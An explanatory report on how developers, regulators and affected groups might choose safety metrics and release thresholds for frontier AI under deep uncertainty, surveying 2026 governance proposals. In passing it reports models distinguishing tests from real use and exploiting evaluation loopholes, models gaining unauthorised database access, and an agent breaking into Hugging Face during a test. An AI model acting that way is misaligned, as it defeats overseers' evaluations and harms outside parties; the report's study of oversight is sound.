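# Choosing safety metrics for frontier AI deployment when stakeholders disagree under deep uncertainty

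## What is being decided, and why the parties cannot agree on the odds

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and software, answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, and work unsupervised on increasingly long tasks. Before a new one reaches the public, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough and on what terms people may use it. Choosing safety metrics means choosing which measurements count in that decision and which results would stop a release. The methods for choosing them when people disagree come mostly from water planning, fisheries, climate science and decision analysis, where officials have long had to act alongside people who dispute both the forecasts and the goals.

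Suppose a developer has trained such a model and a body must choose among four options. Broad release lets anyone with an account use the model from the first day. Staged release starts with a small group and widens access as results come in. Release to vetted users only limits access to, say, hospitals and security firms that have passed a check, with no promise of wider access. The body can also hold the model back. Today the developer mostly makes this choice alone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage the risks of these models remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices law.

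Developers, regulators and affected groups all have a stake in the choice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of over $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Lipschultz and Metz, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, 2026). A developer that delays a release loses sales and may lose its place to a rival. If it releases a model that does damage, it may face lawsuits and lose customers, though much of the damage would fall on other people. Regulators earn nothing from a release, but they answer for the harm they allow and, less visibly, for the useful products they keep from people. Affected groups, such as patients, workers, volunteers who maintain open-source software and power grid operators, bear the effects of a deployment without building or regulating the model. They may also want different things from each other. A patient whose disease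 no doctor can identify may want the model immediately, while the maintainer of a widely used software library may want six months' warning because they will have to patch every flaw the model helps strangers find.

### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

Risk analysts have a standard way to handle a choice like this. They list the possible outcomes of each option, give each outcome a probability and a value, multiply the two, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. The total for option *a* is its expected utility, EU(*a*) = Σ p(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*), where *s* runs over the possible states of the world, p(*s*) is the probability of each state and u(*a*, *s*) is the value of option *a* in that state. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call this "predict-then-act" in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They write that it is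 the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold. A car insurer with records of a million past accidents roughly meets those assumptions.

Deep uncertainty is what remains when the assumptions fail. By the definition of Lempert and colleagues, it exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

1. the models that describe how the main forces at work relate to each other, and so how actions lead to outcomes;
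2. the probabilities of the key variables in those models;
3. how to value the outcomes.

The argument over World3 is an example of a dispute about models. World3 was the computer model behind *Limits to Growth*, a study of the world economy for the Club of Rome. In most of its runs, growth outran resources and then collapsed. Economists objected that the model left out prices, which rise when a resource becomes scarce and lead people to use less of it or switch to something else. Better data on the model's inputs would not have ended the argument, because the two sides disagreed about which mechanisms belonged in the model.

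Lempert and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that it helps to use experts' best guesses as the probabilities in the standard method. Experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. Stakeholders also know which assumptions favour which policies, so they will tend to choose probabilities that support the position they already hold, for ideological, financial or other reasons. Interests can therefore distort the decision before anyone has measured anything. Even if both are sincere, a developer whose revenue depends on a release has a motive to underestimate the chance of harm, and an official who will take the blame has a motive to overestimate it.

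### Disagreement about facts, disagreement about values

Models and probabilities are matters of fact, even when the facts are hard to establish, while the worth of an outcome is a matter of values. An example with invented numbers shows why a body should keep them separate. Suppose the worry is that criminals will use the new model to attack hospitals. Broad release brings 10 units of benefit but does 100 units of harm if the attacks happen. Release to vetted users brings 4 units of benefit and does 10 units of harm if the attacks happen, perhaps through a stolen password. Let p be the probability of attacks, assumed for simplicity to be the same under both options. Broad release then scores 10 − 100p and vetted release scores 4 − 10p, so broad release scores higher only if p is below 6/90, or about 6.7%.

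Say the developer puts p at 2% and the regulator puts it at 15%. Broad release then scores 8 and vetted release 3.8 on the developer's estimate, while on the regulator's they score −5 and 2.5. The two parties assign the same value to each outcome and disagree only about p, a question of fact, so the remedy is evidence. Security testers can attack a copy of a hospital network with and without the model's help, and the result should change at least one party's estimate.

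Now suppose everyone accepts 4%, but a hospital representative counts the harm three times as heavily as the developer does, because her patients would suffer it. The developer still prefers broad release, by 6 to 3.6, while she prefers vetted release, by 2.8 to −2. More testing would delay the decision without bringing them together, because they already agree on what the model would do. Changing the terms might help. The developer could pay for the hospitals' defences, the hospitals could get the model some months before anyone else, or the body could openly settle how much each objective counts against the others (its criterion weights).

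Evidence cannot settle some questions of fact either, at least in the time available. Lempert and colleagues concede that science can narrow some disputes, such as the one over climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that follows from a given rise in greenhouse gases. They do not expect the same for the chance that new technology will make emission cuts much cheaper. The hospital case seems similar. Testers can find out within weeks whether a model can break into a copy of a network, but they can't find out from such a test how many criminals will attempt a break-in next year.

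### Whether frontier deployment qualifies

Deep uncertainty applies to particular harms, above all the rare, severe and new ones, and the same model can also pose harms whose odds can be measured. A developer with millions of logged conversations can estimate how often its model gives a wrong drug dose, and the standard method may serve well for that harm. There is also a fair objection to applying the concept to model releases at all, because they take effect within days. Lempert and colleagues wrote about plans that reach 25 to 100 years ahead, demonstrated their approach on global sustainable development, and accepted ordinary probabilities for many short-term problems. However, their definition contains no time limit, and they describe long-term policy as one example of a wider class. The concept has also been used extensively outside AI. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty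 in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) traces how the UN's climate panel drew on it more and more over 25 years.

All three parts of the definition apply to those harms. The relationship between a model's test results and its later behaviour has become less clear. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment. They also report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That finding does not give a probability, but the companies had to base their decisions on it.

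Values are harder to observe. The nearest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). It found that 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 42.0% of the public. The gap was wider on whether AI will make people better at difficult decisions, which 58.3% of experts and 36.9% of the public expected, while 39% of the public expected people to get worse at them. Some of this disagreement is about what will happen, and some is probably about what "positive" means. The percentages cannot separate the two, and a deployment body will have the same difficulty interpreting disagreement among its own members.

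### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts of AI progress help a deployment body judge how long a safeguard will last and what a six-month delay would gain or lose. Some of these forecasts come from the institute's survey. Others come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland revised their dates in April, and from *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi's November response to a later update.

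| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | "Automated Coder": an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the expert panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
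| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI model succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more | Median 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters), 2037 (public) |
| Zvi | An AI that can fully automate AI research and development | Under 50% for 2027, though "not so far under" |

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the definitions. The institute's AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A company could stop needing programmers long before AI meets that standard. The institute's date is also conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that the standard has been met, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Averaging the two dates would not produce a meaningful forecast,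 because they refer to different events.

Forecasters still disagree when they use the same definitions. Three groups answered the same question about the eight-hour software tasks, and their medians span nine years. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and a definition but still differ by two years. Among the institute's experts, the median forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, a gap of 26 years.

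The forecasts also change quickly. In three months, Kokotajlo brought his median date for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029, and Lifland brought his forward from early 2032, partly because both now thought the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling faster. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the abilities such a system would need, because one new model had impressed him. In August the AI Futures Project added two more forecasting methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programming. On 10 November it published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

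Bengio and colleagues offer no date, but consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five kinds of expert forecast, concludes that every group has shortened its estimates and that none seems especially reliable. None of these people was estimating the chance that a particular model will hurt someone, so a body cannot take its p from their medians. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. That lesson is more usable than any of the dates.

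### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected against serious harm.

Events in 2026 supplied some of the missing evidence, but the dilemma remains. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), notes that once-hypothetical risks have now been documented, with models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. Waiting did produce knowledge, but through incidents that harmed people who had not agreed to bear the risk. The study still restates the dilemma in almost the same words. It examines SB 53, a Californian law meant to generate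 evidence with less harm. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have powers to verify the companies' claims. How much evidence this yields will depend on whether officials are able to check those claims.

Staged release applies the same idea to a single model, letting the body learn from a small group of users before it exposes everyone. This works for harms that appear early and the developer can reverse. It helps much less with harms that appear only when millions of people use the model, and not at all once the public has downloaded the model's files, because no one can recall them.

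### The terms and the order of work

Four terms recur at every stage, and the hospital case can illustrate them, again with invented numbers.

An *indicator* is a measured quantity that the body uses to judge safety, such as the share of 20 copied hospital networks that the model breaks into. This example is a *proxy indicator* because it stands in for what people care about, attacks on real hospitals.

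A *threshold* is the value of an indicator or risk estimate beyond which the body judges a deployment unacceptable without further safeguards. For example, the body might set it at 10 of the 20 networks.

A *trigger* is a value, set in advance and usually short of the threshold, that starts an agreed action when it is observed. At 6 networks, for instance, the developer must stop adding new users until outside testers have repeated the measurement. The gap between 6 and the threshold of 10 gives people time to act.

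A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, restrict who has access, or monitor use for signs of an attack.

The work follows a fixed order, though the body may have to return to earlier steps. First, somebody decides who sits on the body and who funds it. The members choose indicators and check that these measure what matters, then set thresholds. They compare the deployment options across many *futures*, each a complete set of assumptions about how the world turns out, and look for a *robust option*, one that does acceptably well in most futures even if it is the best in none. When models or experts produce conflicting *projections* of an indicator or a harm, the members decide how much weight to give each projection. They then have to decide as a group, even though they still disagree about values. After the release,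 they monitor the effects and change course by rules they wrote beforehand, a practice known as *adaptive management*. A party with enough at stake can try to bias the result at any step.

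## Who chooses the indicators, who pays and who is missing

As of December 2026, there is no body in which developers, regulators and affected groups jointly decide on a model's release. There are laws, bills, pledges and one planned institution. Under most of them, the developer picks the indicators for its own model, and none of those described here gives affected groups a vote.

### The bodies as they stand in December 2026

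In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, an American body that would test the most capable models before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes his design. AI companies would fund the body and the US government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, they would have to pass the body's tests before deploying a model in the United States.

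OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Li (2026), in a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn, also blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. An aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but stronger sources do not confirm it, so the Authority is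 best treated as a plan.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July, would have a public official oversee the private testers. Under the bill as introduced, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license private verifiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Each of the largest developers would have to retain a verifier and give it access to unredacted records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

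The Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, and Trahan is rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may advance it without Obernolte, who has not yet accepted her changes. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

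Some states already have laws, including California, whose SB 53 leaves risk management to the companies but requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state. Officials can seek fines for violations, but the law does not let them block a release. Singer and colleagues note in their Carnegie study of SB 53 that it inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315). Californian legislators have also proposed a system of state-approved private bodies to certify models (SB 813) and a state register of AI auditors through which people could report misconduct (AB 1405).

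The European Union has the broadest power to stop a model. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission supervises these companies through its AI Office and can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

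Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory framework. On 3 December, company representatives met the administration's AI task force and set deadlines. Each company is to have an external auditor by 31 December, and an independent committee of its own board is to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

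The Paris call for AI safety and security, announced on 9 November, has more signatories but is no more enforceable. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts six governments and ten companies, which promise some independent testing, early warnings and shutdowns when systems go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts only seven companies and notes that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions.

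Some developers have also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can see much more than one who gets a finished model for a few weeks. But the company grants this access voluntarily, and no law described here would stop it from withdrawing that access.

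| Body or law | Who sits or decides | Who pays | Who supplies the data | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | A working group from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; leaders not yet named | Mostly industry, under Hassabis's proposal | Developers and possibly the Authority's own testers | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, as introduced) | Under Secretary of Commerce and licensed verifiers | Developers retain their verifiers | Developers, with full access for verifiers | Secretary of Commerce, for limited periods |
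| California's SB 53 (law) | The developer, within duties set by the state | The developer; taxpayers fund the officials | The developer | The developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (law and voluntary code) | Independent chairs wrote the Code; the AI Office supervises | Public money for the AI Office; developers pay for their own assessments | Developers, and the AI Office when it investigates | European Commission |
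| White House accord (nonbinding) | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Paris call (nonbinding) | Signatory governments and companies | Not specified | Developers and independent testers | The developer |

None of the designs in the table gives patients, workers or hospital managers a seat of their own. The closest is Hassabis's board, which would give open-source developers a voice. People without a seat have used elections instead. Crowell & Moring report that voters in November approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and that 56% of those in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Local ballot measures can stop a data centre from being built, but they are a poor way to choose which tests a model must pass.

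### How control shapes the indicators before anyone measures

A party that can decide which tests count doesn't need to falsify them. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry turns regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this might happen in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics and 9 the management of information. These counts reflect what experts believe companies attempt, not how often the attempts succeed, and the interviews predate every arrangement in the table except the early work on the EU Code.

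Definitions often set the agenda. Hassabis's proposal names cyberattacks, biological weapons, and deceptive or autonomous behaviour as the dangers to test, so the categories are fixed before the board has members. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a catastrophic risk must involve harm above a set size in a single incident. A model that gave thousands of patients slightly wrong doses, one at a time, would not meet that definition however many it hurt. There are good reasons to concentrate on disasters, since other laws cover medical harm, but the patients' representative would find her main question already settled when she arrived.

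The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a rival bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. An indicator that counted incidents under the bill's definitions might well have missed the breach that prompted the bill.

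Time limits also affect which indicators are chosen. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the federal government access to a model about a month before its release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is long enough to test a model's attacks on copies of hospital networks, but probably too short for a trial that follows hospital staff as they use the model, so a body bound to that schedule will lean towards laboratory tests. Outsiders cannot easily check which tests the government chose, because the process is confidential. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter asking the White House to release the framework behind the process.

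Choosing members is hard because so few people can do the work. Li names Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano as candidates for scientific adviser to the Standards Authority, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list. Christiano already sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie study, one member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, another has moved to the Californian office of emergency services, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. These ties don't show that anyone's judgement is biased, but a body that insists on both technical skill and no ties will have few candidates.

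Funders have the most influence when they can withdraw their money. If three companies voluntarily supply a body's budget, each can threaten to leave over an indicator it dislikes, and the body's staff will know this without being told. The Standards Authority would face a further difficulty because it would write the criteria that determine which models need evaluation. Li reports that Meta and many open-source developers will probably stay outside the first round, at least until their models reach the required level. The founders would then have a commercial interest in a technical choice, since a stricter indicator could push their customers towards rivals that do not have to meet it, while a broader one could burden those rivals.

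Taking part requires time and staff, which keeps people out even when participation is open. A large developer can assign a lawyer and two engineers to every working group. A volunteer who maintains a software library in the evenings cannot read and answer a long technical draft within weeks, and a hospital would have to take a security specialist away from defending its network. Small companies make a similar complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and wrote of the rules that "the dispute is over who writes them". Cohere competes with those labs, so his objection is also self-interested, but his description of the dispute seems right.

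A party that expects to lose in one place can try to move the decision to another. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts how a Republican legislator's bill on frontier AI passed a Utah House committee without dissent. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there that it was "categorically opposed". The fight over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, is a larger case. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project says the draft behind the FRONTIER Act "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Trahan's November version would instead let stricter state laws survive.

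Companies have a legitimate reason to want one set of rules. If each of the 50 states chose its own indicators, developers would have to repeat similar tests, and the results might be hard to compare. But with a single venue, a party only has to win there to get the rules it wants everywhere. Legislators also protect their own venues. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their committees.

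### A worked case: the EU Code of Practice

The drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest anyone has come to having a large, mixed group choose what frontier developers must assess. In 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Roughly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on three drafts. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act.

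The list of risks changed during drafting. In the first draft, of November 2024, the chairs placed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, the most serious category, together with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The third draft, of March 2025, put discrimination on a separate list of risks that companies might consider. The final Code names four risks that signatories with the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These companies must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they judge which ones qualify. They therefore need some way of measuring how much their models help with cyberattacks, but they need a measure of discrimination only if their own analysis identifies it as a systemic risk.

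Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, and the German group LobbyControl argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that the process favoured the companies. Model providers such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI got dedicated workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups, by this account, were mostly limited to large online meetings where participants voted for the questions they wanted answered. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected separately to the optional list of risks.

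The companies also complained, but they found the Code too strict. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that parts of it could slow approvals or expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

In the drafts, the chairs said they aimed to balance clear commitments with enough flexibility to keep up with the technology. The AI Act gives them at least a partial defence on discrimination, because it defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. Some of the unequal access, if it was a bias, also came from the Act, which legislators passed before the chairs first met. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up codes of practice, while civil society groups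 may "support the process".

It is therefore unclear whether lobbying moved discrimination off the main list. The critics infer influence from access, but the chairs could have reached the same result by reading the definition strictly. The companies' complaints do not prove that the chairs resisted them either, because companies have reason to complain about whatever obligations remain. A stronger test would compare what each side requested in writing with what changed between drafts. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) made this comparison for 40 American federal rules and found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, with no similar shift towards other groups. A researcher with access to all the comments on the Code could try the same comparison.

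### The case for industry-led bodies, and the record of FINRA

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and they own the computers needed to test them. Hassabis wrote that funding for the body "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", partly because it must attract people whom the labs would otherwise hire. According to Li, some members of the group planning the Standards Authority doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models. Public testers also see advantages in cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute has three years of experience with frontier models, yet its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers the institute's expertise to an industry-wide effort and says the institute does not want to mandate requirements.

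Companies can also act sooner. The FRONTIER Act as introduced allows 180 days for each of its three main sets of rules, so if it became law on 1 March 2027, the rules would not be due until late August. The Standards Authority could publish its first tests months earlier if it launches on schedule. A body that must choose indicators for a model due next spring may have only an imperfect industry test available.

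Both Hassabis and the three companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA writes and enforces rules for American brokerages, which pay for it through fees, and its board has more public members than industry members. The Standards Authority so far lacks two of FINRA's features. Federal law obliges nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. FINRA can therefore enforce a fine on a firm or a ban on a broker. Stan notes that nobody has set out the Standards Authority's enforcement powers, and a developer that disliked a result could presumably leave.

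Even with those powers, FINRA's record is mixed. Its staff and those of its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage repeatedly without uncovering his fraud, and a review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 criticised its examinations. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers the disclosure records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Around half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found work in the industry again within a year. The study had no comparable market without FINRA, so its figures do not show that FINRA fails to reduce misconduct. The study was possible only because brokers' disciplinary histories are public, a feature worth copying.

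Self-regulation without penalties has a worse record. The American chemical industry created the Responsible Care safety programme after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, when gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in India. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found no sign that members reduced pollution faster than other chemical firms, and some sign that they did so more slowly. They suggest that poor performers joined for the reputation. Hassabis is also counting on reputation. He told Axios, as TechCentral reports, that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset". The chemical programme gives reason to doubt that prestige is enough, although a handful of AI developers under constant public attention may behave differently from a whole industry.

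### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Almost all the evidence for reforming such bodies comes from outside AI. The most direct evidence supports making them independent of the company under review and changing the terms of its funding. There is less evidence for funded seats and citizens' panels, and only indirect evidence for publishing dissents.

Independent members can hold a majority on a board and still not control its decisions if the other members vote together. Suppose a board has five independent members and four from developers, and all four want to drop a costly indicator and need one more vote to do so. If each independent member decides separately and has a 20% chance of agreeing with them, the developers win with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If dropping an indicator takes six votes, the developers need two of the five, and their chance falls to about 26%. These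 numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the voting rule can matter as much as the number of independent seats.

The definition of independence matters too. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined votes by experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it, but members who also had ties to its competitors were not. A body deciding on one developer's model should therefore first exclude people tied only to that developer. The finding is less reassuring when a body chooses indicators for all developers, because they may share an interest in easier ones.

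A levy is a compulsory charge that every developer pays by a fixed formula, whatever the body it funds decides. Developers therefore can't threaten to leave and take their money with them, as they can with voluntary contributions or a fee for each review. The FDA's experience suggests that the conditions attached to the money deserve as much attention as how it is raised. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return it has worked to deadlines for its reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. A levy that came with a fixed 30-day review could have the same weakness. There is better experimental evidence on the separate question of how individual auditors are paid and assigned.

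The EU already pays for organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests in European standard-setting, and California compensates groups that take part in cases before its utility regulator. These schemes show that public money can remove cost as a barrier to taking part in technical proceedings. It is much less clear whether the groups' presence changes the outcome, and in European standards work the funded organisations generally have no vote. Nobody appears to have tried funding voting seats for affected groups in decisions on frontier AI. A deployment body could try this cheaply by paying a hospital association for a security specialist's time and giving her a vote and the same documents as the developer's engineers.

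**Citizens' panels.** Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried a version of this by asking about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then training a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed about as well on other tests. This suggests that public input can be put into a form engineers can use. But the participants chose principles for a model's behaviour, not safety indicators, and Anthropic kept control of how the results were used. France's climate convention of 2019–20 shows why that control matters. Its 150 randomly chosen citizens worked for months and made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but the government later weakened or dropped many of them.

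A body that decides on AI deployment could publish its members' dissents, as the Bank of England does when its monetary policy committee votes on interest rates. Gerlach-Kristen (2004), in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?*, found that the size and direction of the minority helped predict later changes in rates, so the dissents added information to the decision itself. Central bankers vote on one number at regular intervals, and a deployment body would have far fewer votes to learn from. But publishing dissents takes almost no effort and doesn't require agreement on who is right. A hospital representative who lost the vote on an indicator could record what she expects it to miss, and the body could check her prediction against the following year's incidents.

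## Choosing indicators and checking that they measure what matters

Ralph Keeney argued in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) that people usually begin with the options in front of them when they should begin with what they want to achieve. A body choosing safety metrics will probably do the same at its first meeting, comparing the developer's benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) with the one the regulator used for the last model. In *Structured Decision Making*, Gregory, Failing and colleagues (2012) built a working method for environmental managers on Keeney's principle, and tested it in communities, boardrooms and stakeholder meetings. They stress that the method only sets out the facts and the members' values side by side for the people making the decision.

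### From objectives to a consequence table

Each party first lists its objectives for the decision. The developer may write "earn revenue this year" and the regulator "no attacks on hospitals". A hospital's security specialist may write "keep the wards open", and a volunteer who maintains open-source software may write "no flood of bug reports".

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, found that people asked to list their objectives left out nearly half of those they later recognised as relevant. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010) attributes this to people considering too few kinds of objective and not thinking hard enough about each kind. Giving people category names helped in its experiments, as did warning them that important objectives were missing and asking them to try again. A deployment body could do both in an afternoon. Members would first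 write their lists alone, so that the developer's list doesn't influence the others, and then go through them again under headings such as patients, defenders, workload and cost.

The members then separate ends from means by asking why each entry matters. A regulator may want the model to refuse requests for attack code because that would mean fewer attacks, which would let hospitals keep treating patients. Refusal is then a means to the end of treating patients. The developer's release date is a means to revenue, which its shareholders regard as an end, and the list should include revenue as openly as the other ends. Members who disagree about a means may find that they share the end it serves. If they confuse means with ends, they may count a model as a success because it refuses every dangerous request, even if criminals get the same help elsewhere.

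Every end needs an indicator. A natural indicator is one that people already use and interpret in the same way, such as days of hospital closure. When none exists, members can write their own scale, called a constructed indicator. For example, 0 could mean no disruption, 1 delayed appointments, 2 cancelled operations, and 3 diverted ambulances. If neither works, they can use a proxy indicator, such as the share of replica hospital networks that a model breaks into.

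Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, set out five tests of a good indicator:

- **Unambiguous.** Everyone who sees a value understands the same thing by it. "High cyber risk" fails this test.
- **Comprehensive.** The indicator covers the whole range of possible results, and members accept any value judgement built into it. A count of hospitals attacked fails if members don't regard a slow morning and a month's closure as equally bad.
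- **Direct.** It describes the consequence people care about. Days of closure do so, and a benchmark score does not.
- **Operational.** Members can get the data in time and use it to weigh one objective against another.
- **Understandable.** The hospital representative can explain the result to her colleagues without an engineer in the room.

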